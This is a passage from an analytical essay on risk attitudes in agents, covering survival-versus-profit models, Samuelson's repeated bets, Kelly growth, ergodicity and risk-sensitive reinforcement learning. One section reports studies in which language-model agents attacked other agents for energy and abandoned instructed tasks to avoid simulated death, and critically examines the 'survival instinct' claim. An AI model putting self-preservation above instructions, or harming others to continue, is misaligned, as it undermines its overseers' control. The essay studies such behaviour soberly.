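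The profit-maximising firm can also choose between safer and riskier lines of business. When its capital is close to zero, it picks the line with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as a firm that cared only about survival would. When its capital is close to b*, it picks the line with the highest average earnings, whatever the variance. The coin-flipper did the opposite in the last round, gambling because it was poor. The firm's earnings fluctuate continuously, so its capital reaches zero without jumping past it, leaving no excess loss for anyone else to cover. The firm also has no deadline. A low budget thus encourages gambling only in combination with something else, such as a loss that exceeds the budget or, as with the hungry bird, too little time to recover.

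Dutta and Radner add a capital market in which investors choose which firms to fund. If firms differ enough in productivity, a highly productive firm can pay investors the going rate without maximising profit. Some of these firms survive for ever, while all the profit maximisers eventually fail, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit. This is further evidence against the claim that competition leaves only one kind of agent. But Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, find that market selection favours firms that maximise profit, even if markets do not behave in the long run as standard models of such firms predict.

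*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) tested whether people would let a profitable firm fail. Each participant watched a firm's cash balance move up and down at random, with upward moves slightly more likely, and set a ceiling on it. The computer paid out any cash above the ceiling to the participant. If the balance fell to zero, the firm was bankrupt for the rest of the period. The period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the firm was lost. A higher ceiling made bankruptcy less likely but put more cash at risk of being lost when the period ended.

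A ceiling of 7 maximised expected earnings in both main treatments. In one, this ceiling also gave the firm a high chance of survival, and participants moved decisively towards it. In the other, it led to frequent bankruptcy, and participants persistently set their ceilings too high, which reduced their earnings. Changes to the feedback, the odds and the wording did not eliminate this pattern.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain why the typical participant set a ceiling above 7 in the second treatment. Someone who dislikes uncertain earnings should withdraw money sooner, because cash in the firm may vanish, even though withdrawing sooner makes bankruptcy more likely. In the supplement to the article, Oprea calculates the best ceilings for participants with CARA utility over their earnings. As risk aversion increases, the best ceiling in the second treatment falls from 7 to 6, 4, 2 and finally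 0, at which point the participant takes all the cash out at once and is certain to go bankrupt. Raising the ceiling above 7 made participants' earnings both riskier and lower on average. Oprea attributes this choice to a widespread bias towards survival.

### Language models with budgets

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models available in 2025. Three were reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3), which can work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model started with $1 and had to choose which coin to play first.

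All five models chose silver when the game had ten rounds. When it had three rounds and the prompt allowed as much computation as necessary, the reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When prompted to answer quickly and intuitively, the reasoning models all switched to silver. These choices match the theory if the models exploited limited liability only when they had time to calculate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the results as qualitative and do not claim statistical significance.

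They interpret the quick answers as a kind of implicit risk aversion, but a simpler explanation is that a model could choose silver just by comparing the averages for a single flip, where silver's is higher. The prompt also does not specify who pays the other $9 after a loss. Gemini 2.0 Flash assumed that a loss would leave it $9 in debt, which would make silver the right choice. Even the correct answers did not always come from consistent reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped its losses at its budget in the three-round calculation but counted the full $10 loss in the last round of the ten-round one.

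Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world with an energy budget but no stated goal. They based it on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gains 50 by reaching a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

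In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

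Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per condition. With so few trials, even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could easily be due to chance. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

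Whether this behaviour is an instinct is open to dispute. Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", and they argue that the effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o supports this view because it shows the model was not merely playing strategically. Later they leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns in their training data, which is full of human reasoning about survival. The effect of the game sentence fits the second explanation at least as well. An agent that fears for its existence should not become peaceful because someone calls its world a game, but a model that continues a story in the style of its prompt might. The prompt encouraged such a story by telling agents that they die without energy and asking them to describe their thoughts and feelings. However, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary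 experiments that used milder words for killing.

In another experiment, the researchers told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When there was poison on the path and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

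Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override instructions, but an agent that turned back may instead have judged correctly that it could not finish the task. The three models that always complied advanced only about 7 squares on average in the poison condition, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. If the treasure was equally far away in both conditions, most of the compliant agents apparently died before they reached it.

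## Does a long horizon favour risk neutrality, or maximum growth?

A long horizon does not settle an agent's attitude to risk. When gains and losses add up, an agent that makes many independent bets can be nearly certain of its average result per bet, so some philosophers argue that it should ignore the risk in each one. When each gain or loss is a percentage of current wealth, they multiply, and an agent that ignores risk will almost certainly lose nearly everything. In both cases, the best choice depends on how much the agent values different final totals.

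### A hundred favourable bets

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that the colleague was making a mistake.

The colleague was relying on the law of large numbers. As the number of independent bets grows, the average result per bet settles near its expected value, which is $50 here. Over 100 tosses, the average has a standard deviation of only $15, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300. But the agent's utility depends on the total, which becomes less certain with more tosses. Its standard deviation rises from $150 for one toss to $1,500 for 100, and the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

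Samuelson's theorem is that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse the whole sequence of bets if it would refuse a single one at every level of wealth it could reach along the way. After 99 tosses, it would rather skip the last one whatever its wealth, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The condition about wealth is demanding. If a risk-averse agent always refuses this bet, the value it places on an extra dollar must fall by at least half with every $300 it gains. After gaining $3,000, it would value an extra dollar less than a thousandth as much as before. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) meets the condition if its coefficient α is above about 0.0048. An agent with logarithmic utility fails to meet it because it accepts a single toss whenever it has more than $200.

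Samuelson warned in a footnote that an agent might refuse one toss at its current wealth and still accept a long sequence. For example, an agent with an empty account might gain one unit of utility from each dollar it wins, while each dollar of overdraft lowers its utility by three units. One toss has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 300 = −50, so the agent refuses. Two tosses have an expected utility of zero and three have 75, so it accepts three. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and common.

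The result is stricter for agents whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, as economists often assume of people. According to *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion*, the more bets such an agent is offered, the richer it must be to accept them all. An agent that would refuse one bet would therefore also refuse a hundred.

Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk rather than repeat it. A hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1 also have an average total of $50, but the total has a standard deviation of $15 and the largest possible loss is $100. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners become safer only if more people share the company. A firm divides its risk when it splits one budget among a hundred trading agents, but adds risks when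 it gives each agent the full budget.

### Plans for a whole life

Samuelson's theorem applies to agents whose risk aversion comes from the curvature of their utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility also allows risk aversion that comes from how an agent weighs probabilities. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each successive improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is the agent's risk function. If r(p) = p² and utility is linear in money, a gamble is worth what the worse of two independent draws from it would pay on average.

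To an agent of this kind, one of Samuelson's tosses is worth −100 + (½)² × 300 = −$25, so it refuses. Three tosses are worth about $9 and a hundred are worth more than $4,000, so it accepts either package. It makes the same choices as Samuelson's colleague at every level of wealth, which no expected-utility maximiser could do.

Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that this agent should accept the single toss too. People constantly face small gambles, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, so each choice is part of a long series. Thoma assumes that a rational agent tries to choose as it would if it considered its whole life at once. She also assumes that it is resolute, meaning it follows the best overall plan even when it would refuse the next gamble considered alone. As the number of gambles grows, the risk-weighted value per gamble approaches the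 expected utility per gamble. The agent therefore treats small gambles almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. It is risk-neutral in money if its utility is linear in money, but any risk aversion that comes from a curved utility function remains.

An agent might predict its own later choices and plan around them instead of being resolute. If it faces exactly 100 tosses, it can foresee that it will refuse the last one. The 99th is then effectively a single toss, so it will refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Yet at the start, it would pay up to about $4,000 to commit itself to accepting them all. Thoma suggests that such an agent may accept each toss if it never knows which will be the last.

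If a defender of Buchak's theory lets agents group their choices however they like, the same risk function can produce almost any behaviour. An agent with this function refuses all the tosses if it considers them two at a time, but accepts them all if it considers them three at a time. A designer who gave an AI agent this risk function would also have to specify how many future choices it considers together.

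In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson (2021) applies the same argument to expected utility theory and finds many exceptions. One example compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured prefers the certain cure unless it will make the same choice more than 2,540 times. If its utility is instead ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, it needs at least 5,060 repetitions to prefer the gamble.

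For a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², Wilkinson puts the number of repetitions at 11, but direct calculation gives about 320,000. The agent values 11 of the gambles at only about 1.1 certain cures, when it could have 11 instead. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion, because few agents will face the same choice that often. Wilkinson also points out that risk aversion persists when the options have equal expected values or when a rare decision has very high stakes. For agents that are not resolute, it persists in the last few decisions of their lives too.

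Wilkinson's general theorem about expected utility claims too much. It states that if absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, enough repetitions will always make the option with the higher expected value better. A counterexample is

u(w) = −exp(−0.01w) − exp(−0.02w).

The risk aversion of this function falls as wealth w grows, yet an agent with this utility would refuse any number of Samuelson's tosses, because it would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth. Wilkinson's proof treats very improbable totals as negligible, but here the disutility of losing every toss grows faster than the probability of that outcome shrinks. The blindness example avoids this problem because nobody can lose anything and each safe choice adds a cure. After thousands of choices, the agent is comparing totals in the thousands, where its utility curve is almost straight. Wilkinson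 does recognise CARA agents as an exception, since past results never change their attitude to the next bet.

### Many agents making the same choice

*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers many agents choosing at the same time instead of one agent making a long series of choices. The argument assumes evidential decision theory, on which an agent judges an option partly by what choosing it would reveal about the rest of the world. If many near-identical agents face similar decisions, an agent that takes a gamble learns that most of the others probably take it too. It should therefore compare many gambles with equally many safe options, even if it decides only once. Copies of one AI system would be an especially clear case, because they would run the same decision procedure.

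If the number of agents is finite, the exceptions for repeated choices still apply. Wilkinson's stronger conclusion requires infinitely many similar agents, which some leading cosmological theories imply. Infinite totals are hard to compare, so Wilkinson adds up the value within larger and larger regions of space and time. With probability 1, the option with the higher expected value produces the larger total in every sufficiently large region. That option is then certain to turn out better, so the agent's attitude to risk no longer matters, even if it has CARA utility.

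This conclusion depends on several disputed premises. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of its own act, so it still faces a single gamble. Wilkinson also assumes that benefits count equally wherever they occur, that their values can be added together, and that similar agents outnumber those that tend to choose the opposite. The argument does not apply to an agent that cares only about how long it stays in operation, since its copies' results don't affect that goal.

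### When gains multiply

Suppose an agent bets all its wealth on a fair coin in each round. Heads adds 50% to its wealth and tails removes 40%. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. On a typical path, with equal numbers of heads and tails, its wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95.

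After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,000 units, but the median is about half a unit. The agent has only a 14% chance of being ahead. Most of the average comes from runs with around 71 heads, and a fair coin gives 71 or more heads in about one in 60,000 sets of 100 tosses.

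A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single run equals the average across many parallel runs. The wealth changes in this game are not ergodic. The law of large numbers still holds, but it applies to the logarithms of the growth factors, because these add up from round to round. If the agent stakes only a fraction f of its wealth each time, its long-run growth rate per round is

g(f) = ½·ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½·ln(1 − 0.4f).

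Long-run growth is highest, at about 0.6% a round, when the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth (f = 0.25). At f = 0.5 growth is zero, and above that the agent's wealth shrinks. Expected wealth, by contrast, is highest when the agent stakes everything.

The stake that maximises long-run growth is known as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p,

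g(f) = p·ln(1 + f) + q·ln(1 − f).

Setting the slope to zero gives p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), so f = p − q. An agent with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of its wealth, and its growth rate is 0.6·ln 1.2 + 0.4·ln 0.8, or about 2% a bet. The table gives results after 100 such bets as multiples of initial wealth.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Average result | Median result |
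|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% | 84,000 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | 83 million | 0 |

If one agent stakes the Kelly fraction and another stakes any other fixed fraction on the same bets, the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows without limit, with probability 1. The Kelly agent also reaches distant wealth targets soonest on average. It takes about 340 bets to multiply its wealth by 1,000, compared with about 460 for an agent staking 10%.

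### Does growth justify logarithmic utility?

Ross notes that maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Anyone who claims that growth is the only rational aim therefore implies that every other utility function is irrational. Ross adds that the best policies tend towards those of agents with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) as the horizon lengthens, and that logarithmic utility is only one member of this family.

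A CRRA agent with η = 2 stakes about 10% of its wealth on the 60% bet, whether it will make one bet or a million. One with η = 0.5 stakes about 38%. Both know that a Kelly agent, which stakes 20%, will almost certainly end up richer if the sequence is long enough. The more cautious agent accepts this because its chance of having less than it started with after 100 bets is about 6%, compared with 18% for the Kelly agent. The less cautious agent accepts it because it values the large fortunes that its higher stake occasionally brings.

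The Kelly agent also needs many bets before it is almost certain to be ahead. Compared with an agent staking 10%, it is ahead with a probability of about 70% after 100 bets and 94% after 1,000. In a 1963 paper, Samuelson objected more generally to choosing whichever option will probably leave the agent better off, because this rule can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X will probably turn out better than doing nothing, and doing nothing will probably turn out better than Z. Yet if X and Z are independent, Z has a 74% chance of turning out better than X. Ranking options by their long-run growth rates avoids such cycles, but actual agents make only a finite number of bets.

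Supporters of the growth criterion reply that they derive the logarithm from how wealth grows, rather than assuming that agents have logarithmic utility. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) adopts an argument developed by Ole Peters, one of its co-authors. The argument is that an expected value averages over infinitely many parallel runs, but an agent lives through only one, so it should maximise growth over time within that run. When each gain or loss is a percentage of current wealth, this means maximising the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. When gains and losses do not depend on current wealth, the agent can maximise the expected change in wealth. The agent's attitude to risk thus follows from how its gains accumulate, whereas an expected-utility maximiser uses the same utility function in both cases.

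This argument correctly describes what happens in almost every run that lasts long enough. However, it supports advice only with the further premise that the agent should disregard the rare runs in which a larger stake pays off. An agent that has linear utility in money and will play only ten rounds can understand the mathematics and still stake everything.

Sometimes the relevant quantity is the average across parallel runs. Suppose a principal has 1,000 agents, each betting on its own coin, which adds 50% to the stake or removes 40%, and divides their combined wealth equally among them after every round. If they stake everything, the total grows by about 5% a round, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. If they all bet on the same coin instead, sharing the money makes no difference, and the total shrinks just as one agent's wealth would. Robson's work on lines of descent,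 described earlier, makes the same distinction between independent and shared risk.

### Does selection favour maximum growth?

Sinn's paper on Weber's law gives an evolutionary argument for logarithmic utility. Weber's law is the psychological finding that people notice proportional changes in a stimulus rather than absolute ones. In Sinn's account, a population that maximises the expected logarithm of its size will, with a probability approaching 1, outgrow a population with any other attitude to risk. This is the Kelly result with offspring in place of money. The argument explains why logarithmic utility might become common when members of a population share the same risks, but it doesn't give an individual with other goals a reason to adopt it.

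If competing investors all face the same bets and reinvest everything, the one with the highest growth rate eventually owns almost all of their combined wealth. But growth also depends on how much they spend. On the 60% bet, suppose a Kelly investor spends 1% of its wealth after each round, while another stakes only 10% of its wealth and spends nothing. The Kelly investor's wealth grows by about 1% a round and the other's by 1.5%, so the more cautious investor eventually owns almost everything. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firms similarly failed because their owners kept withdrawing money. Competition selects for a combination of betting and saving, so it need not favour logarithmic utility.

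### What an average reward leaves out

Many reinforcement-learning researchers use the average reward per step over an endless horizon as an objective. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective still takes an expectation across runs, although it sounds like a measure of how a single agent fares over time. In the game with the 50% gain and 40% loss, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth at every horizon, so an average-reward agent would do that, even though a single agent that keeps staking everything loses money in the long run.

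Gains and losses that occur only for a limited time also don't affect the average. A robot that destroys a million units' worth of equipment while learning, and then earns one unit a step forever, scores the same as one that earns one unit a step from the beginning. Variability doesn't affect the average either, so a steady reward of 1 scores the same as a coin flip between +101 and −99 at every step.

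An average-reward agent can even accept a high risk of ruin. Suppose one policy safely earns 1 unit a step for ever. Another has a 40% chance of ruining the agent immediately and otherwise earns 2 units a step for ever. The second policy's expected average is 1.2, so the agent chooses it. If every policy eventually leads to ruin, the agent is indifferent between them, as is an agent that maximises its chance of surviving for ever.

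In some environments, these averages carry no long-run risk, because the average reward in almost every run equals the expected average. Baumann and colleagues prove this for a model with finitely many states and a fixed reward for each transition, provided that the agent eventually settles into the same group of recurring states wherever it starts and is not locked into a fixed cycle. These conditions fail if some runs end in ruin and others in lasting safety, because those runs settle into different states and have different averages. They also fail in the coin game, where wealth has no stable distribution.

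To illustrate the problem, the tutorial uses a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each successful delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps and carries a 1% chance that someone will destroy the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

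The mistake here comes mainly from looking only one trip ahead. If a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total for any plan of 23 or more trips, so a risk-neutral agent planning that far ahead would take it. In the coin game, by contrast, a longer horizon makes the problem worse, because the expected wealth comes from increasingly rare runs.

### Training agents to maximise growth

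In 2023, Baumann and colleagues tested whether a standard learning algorithm would fall into this trap. They used proximal policy optimisation, which gradually adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its expected reward. The agent started with 100 units and chose what fraction of its wealth to stake on the coin in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 units and the mean was 115.

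They then trained a new agent with the change in the logarithm of wealth as its reward. Its median final wealth was 5,645 units and its mean was 15,883. This is a large improvement, although an agent that always staked the Kelly fraction of 25% would have had a median of about 50,000. Some training runs with the logarithmic reward also got stuck on never betting.

The first agent did worse even on the mean, which it was supposed to maximise, because 100 runs were too few to include its rare successes. When the researchers ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. A comparison of the two agents' average results could therefore have favoured either one, depending on the number of test runs.

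The designer can choose the logarithm here because they know that gains are proportional to wealth. For cases where the designer does not know how rewards accumulate, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation h of the accumulated reward from data. The slope of h at x is 1/√v(x), where v(x) is the variance of the next change when the accumulated reward is x. In the coin game, the standard deviation of each change is proportional to current wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/x and h is a logarithm. If the variance is the same at every level, h is a straight line and the agent remains risk-neutral. The algorithm then rewards the agent for changes in h. Trained this way, the agent learned a winning policy for the coin game and performed better on two standard tests, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target.

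The 2026 tutorial describes two other approaches. One maximises a weighted combination of expected reward and estimated growth. It estimates growth from the geometric mean of recent rewards in a single run, so the agent need not remember its whole history. With all the weight on growth, this method also learned a winning strategy for the coin game, but it currently works only when the agent has a limited set of distinct actions.

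The other approach leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, carrying its wealth from one choice to the next. The agent can then learn how repeated gains and losses compound. In the version with two actions, the agent either takes a safe option or bets everything. For the coin that adds 50% or removes 40%, an agent that maximises expected wealth bets rather than keeping its money until the chance of a loss exceeds about 56%. An agent that maximises growth stops betting at about 44%. As training episodes became longer, the agents' switching point moved from the expected-value threshold towards the growth threshold.

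Researchers have so far applied these methods only to fairly simple simulated tasks. In a more complicated environment, the right transformation may depend on the agent's situation and actions, and the agent would have to learn it while learning what to do. Baumann and colleagues also note that nobody has developed a principled way to measure how far a task departs from ergodicity. A designer may therefore not know in advance whether an agent trained on expected reward will do well in a typical run.

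## What do risk-sensitive objectives change?

A risk-sensitive objective replaces expected total reward with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. An agent with this objective turns down some gambles that a risk-neutral agent would accept, but which ones depends on the measure. Most of the common measures also violate the expected-utility axioms, and an agent that uses such a measure can make a plan and later abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

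### Four measures applied to one gamble

Suppose a gamble X has a 90% chance of paying 20 units, an 8% chance of paying nothing and a 2% chance of losing 100. Its average payoff is 16. Four measures score it differently:

- The exponential (or entropic) criterion is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent, −(1/α)·ln E[exp(−αX)].
- Mean minus variance is E[X] − λ·Var[X], where λ sets the penalty for variability.
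- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction δ of cases. If δ is 5%, these are the 2% of cases that lose 100 and another 3% that pay nothing, so the CVaR is −2/0.05 = −40.
- Rank-dependent utility weights each improvement on the worst outcome by a function r(p) of its probability, as Buchak's theory, described earlier, does.

The economist John Quiggin proposed a rank-dependent theory in 1982. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) keeps utility linear in money, so all risk aversion comes from r. Buchak's theory has the same form as Quiggin's, but she defends it as an account of rational choice.

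The table also scores two altered versions of the gamble. The rank-dependent row uses linear utility.

| Measure | Original gamble | Middle outcome pays 200 instead of 0 | Worst outcome loses 1,000 instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 | 32 | −2 |
| Exponential, α = 0.02 | 9.3 | 14.2 | −804 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.01 | 13.0 | 4.6 | −206 |
| CVaR, δ = 5% | −40 | −28 | −400 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 12.2 | 16.4 | −23 |

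Given a choice between the original gamble and a sure 10 units, agents using the exponential criterion or CVaR take the sure amount, while agents using the other two measures gamble. When the worst loss grows, the exponential score falls the most, because the weight on a loss rises exponentially with its size.

Mean minus variance can fall when an outcome improves. Raising the middle outcome from 0 to 200 lowers the score from 13.0 to 4.6 because the unusual gain adds to the variance. For small α, though, mean minus variance with λ = α/2 approximates the exponential criterion, as Granados and Pacheco (2026) note in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. At α = 0.002, the original gamble scores about 15.7 on both. Papers use different sign conventions for the exponential parameter, so a positive value means risk-seeking in Granados and Pacheco's paper but risk-averse in *Provably Efficient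 Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026).

Of the four risk-sensitive measures in the table, only the exponential criterion satisfies the expected-utility axioms. CVaR, for example, violates independence. An agent using 5% CVaR prefers a sure zero to a gamble with a 10% chance of −10 and a 90% chance of 100. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or a sure −10. The worst 5% of cases are then −10 whichever option it chooses, so it becomes indifferent between them.

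CVaR is a rank-dependent measure with linear utility. For δ = 5%, r(p) is zero until p reaches 95% and then rises linearly to 1. Other functions r can fit the choices in the £2,400 lottery that no utility function could fit. With r(p) = p/(2 − p), an agent values the 34-ticket gamble at £2,357 and takes the certain £2,400. With the 66 blank tickets added, it switches to the £2,500 option, which it values at £494, compared with £492 for the £2,400 option.

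### Training an agent on CVaR

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the program adds up the reward in each.
2. The program finds the total R* that marks the edge of the worst fraction δ and discards every episode above it.
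3. For each remaining episode with total R, the program works out which change to the agent's parameters would make its actions in that episode more likely. It multiplies this change by R − R*, which is zero or negative.
4. The program averages the results and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The actions that led to the worst totals become less likely, and the agent plays a new batch.

With δ = 5%, the program throws away 95% of its data, including the episodes in which the agent did well. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure "blindness to success". In their maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. A short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route has a lower average score but a higher CVaR. Early in training, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the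 agent met the guard or never reached the target, so the program never learns from a successful trip along the long route.

Training can also stop altogether. If more than 5% of episodes tie for the lowest total, R equals R* in every episode that the program keeps, and the adjustment is zero. In one standard run on the maze, as many as 90% of episodes tied. Under a bound proved by Greenberg and colleagues, training has less than a one in ten million chance of recovering within a million updates if a quarter of episodes tie, δ is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes.

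Their remedy starts with δ = 100%, which is ordinary risk-neutral training, and gradually lowers it while deliberately sampling more dangerous conditions, such as episodes with a guard. This sampling requires some control over the training environment. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) add in *Return Capping* that an agent trained this way may get stuck on the risk-neutral policy if the cautious one is very different.

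Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but count any total above a cap C as C. They prove that maximising the average capped total gives the best CVaR policy if C equals the value of R* under that policy. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the program estimates it during training. In one of their test games, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises the average but leaves the agent with nothing 74% of the time. Mead and colleagues report consistently better results than earlier methods across their test environments.

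In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) compared several methods in a maze where one square on the shortest route gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. Standard CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high rewards but did not find the cautious route in every run. Their method, which adds a learning signal that uses all the episodes, reliably found that route. It also did best at landing a simulated spacecraft away from a zone with random rewards, and at balancing a pole while avoiding another such zone.

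These successes are small in scale. Luo and Delage placed the danger in a fixed area, and the agent met it almost every time it went there, whereas a real catastrophe may be rare and happen somewhere unexpected. They have not proved that their learning signal leads to the best policy from any starting point. They also left out some standard walking tasks because agents could score well while wandering near the start, which made it hard to tell whether the agents were being cautious.

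### Training an agent on the exponential criterion

An agent using the exponential criterion can learn from every episode, but the numbers involved can become too large or too small for a computer to handle. Granados and Pacheco explain that the agent learns

Z(s, a) = E[exp(−α × total future reward)]

for each state s and action a. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it computes exp(−αr) times its estimate of Z for the best action in s′. It moves Z(s, a) towards this target, then recovers the value of the action as −(1/α)·ln Z(s, a). It can't average the logarithms directly, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average.

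If α is 1 and the agent expects a future reward of 200, Z is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. When Granados and Pacheco trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, only one of four risk settings led to the best policy. All four led to it after they made the program learn the logarithm of Z and limited the size of each adjustment. Nothing in this task is random, so the result demonstrates numerical stability but not caution. They also report that their full method reliably learned risk-sensitive policies in harder simulated control tasks. Udovichenko and colleagues address the same instability with a training loss designed not to depend on the absolute size of the values.

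*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the criterion changes the agent's choice. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a reward of 1 per step, but each time it carries a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently into a state with a reward of −10 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.92 and the safe one at 0.83, so it chooses the risky action. The paper's exponential-utility agent values the risky action at −47.6 and the safe one at 0, so it chooses the safe action.

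### How a CVaR agent abandons its plan

Suppose an agent maximises its 5% CVaR. It has a 95% chance of earning 100. Otherwise it suffers a setback and must choose between a sure 20 and a coin flip for 50 or nothing.

At the start, the setback makes up exactly the worst 5% of cases. The agent's CVaR is 20 if it plans to take the sure amount and 25 if it plans to flip the coin, so it plans to flip. After a setback, it applies the same measure to the choice that remains. The sure amount is worth 20, but the worst 5% of coin flips all yield nothing. The agent therefore takes the sure amount, even though its plan already allowed for everything it has learned. At the start, it would have given up as much as 5 units to bind itself to the coin flip.

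This inconsistency can be fatal for an agent with a lifespan objective. Suppose each offer has a 99% chance of doubling the agent's remaining L periods and a 1% chance of shutting it down. For up to five offers, the 5% CVaR of accepting n of them is

2^n × L × (1 − (1 − 0.99^n)/0.05).

This is highest at n = 4, so the agent plans to accept four offers and then stop, which gives it a 96% chance of survival. But after four wins, it faces the same problem with a larger L, and it plans to accept four more. If it keeps making new plans and the offers never run out, it is certain to be shut down eventually.

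The exponential criterion avoids this problem for undiscounted rewards, because past results don't change a CARA agent's attitude to the next gamble. Discounting brings the problem back. With γ = 0.99, rewards 69 steps away count half as much, so an agent with α = 0.02 treats a gamble that far away as if α were 0.01. It would value the original gamble X at 13.8 and plan to take it over a sure 10, but when the time came, it would value X at 9.3 and take the 10.

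### Two repairs and their costs

One repair makes the agent keep to its original plan. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(X) = the highest value, over all numbers y, of y − E[max(y − X, 0)]/δ.

For a fixed y, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below y, which is an expected-utility problem. The designer adds the reward collected so far to the state, finds the best policy for each y and then picks the best y. In the setback example, y = 50 works. The sure 20 falls short by 30 and the coin flip by 25 on average, so the agent flips the coin as planned. In the lifespan example, the agent stops after four wins.

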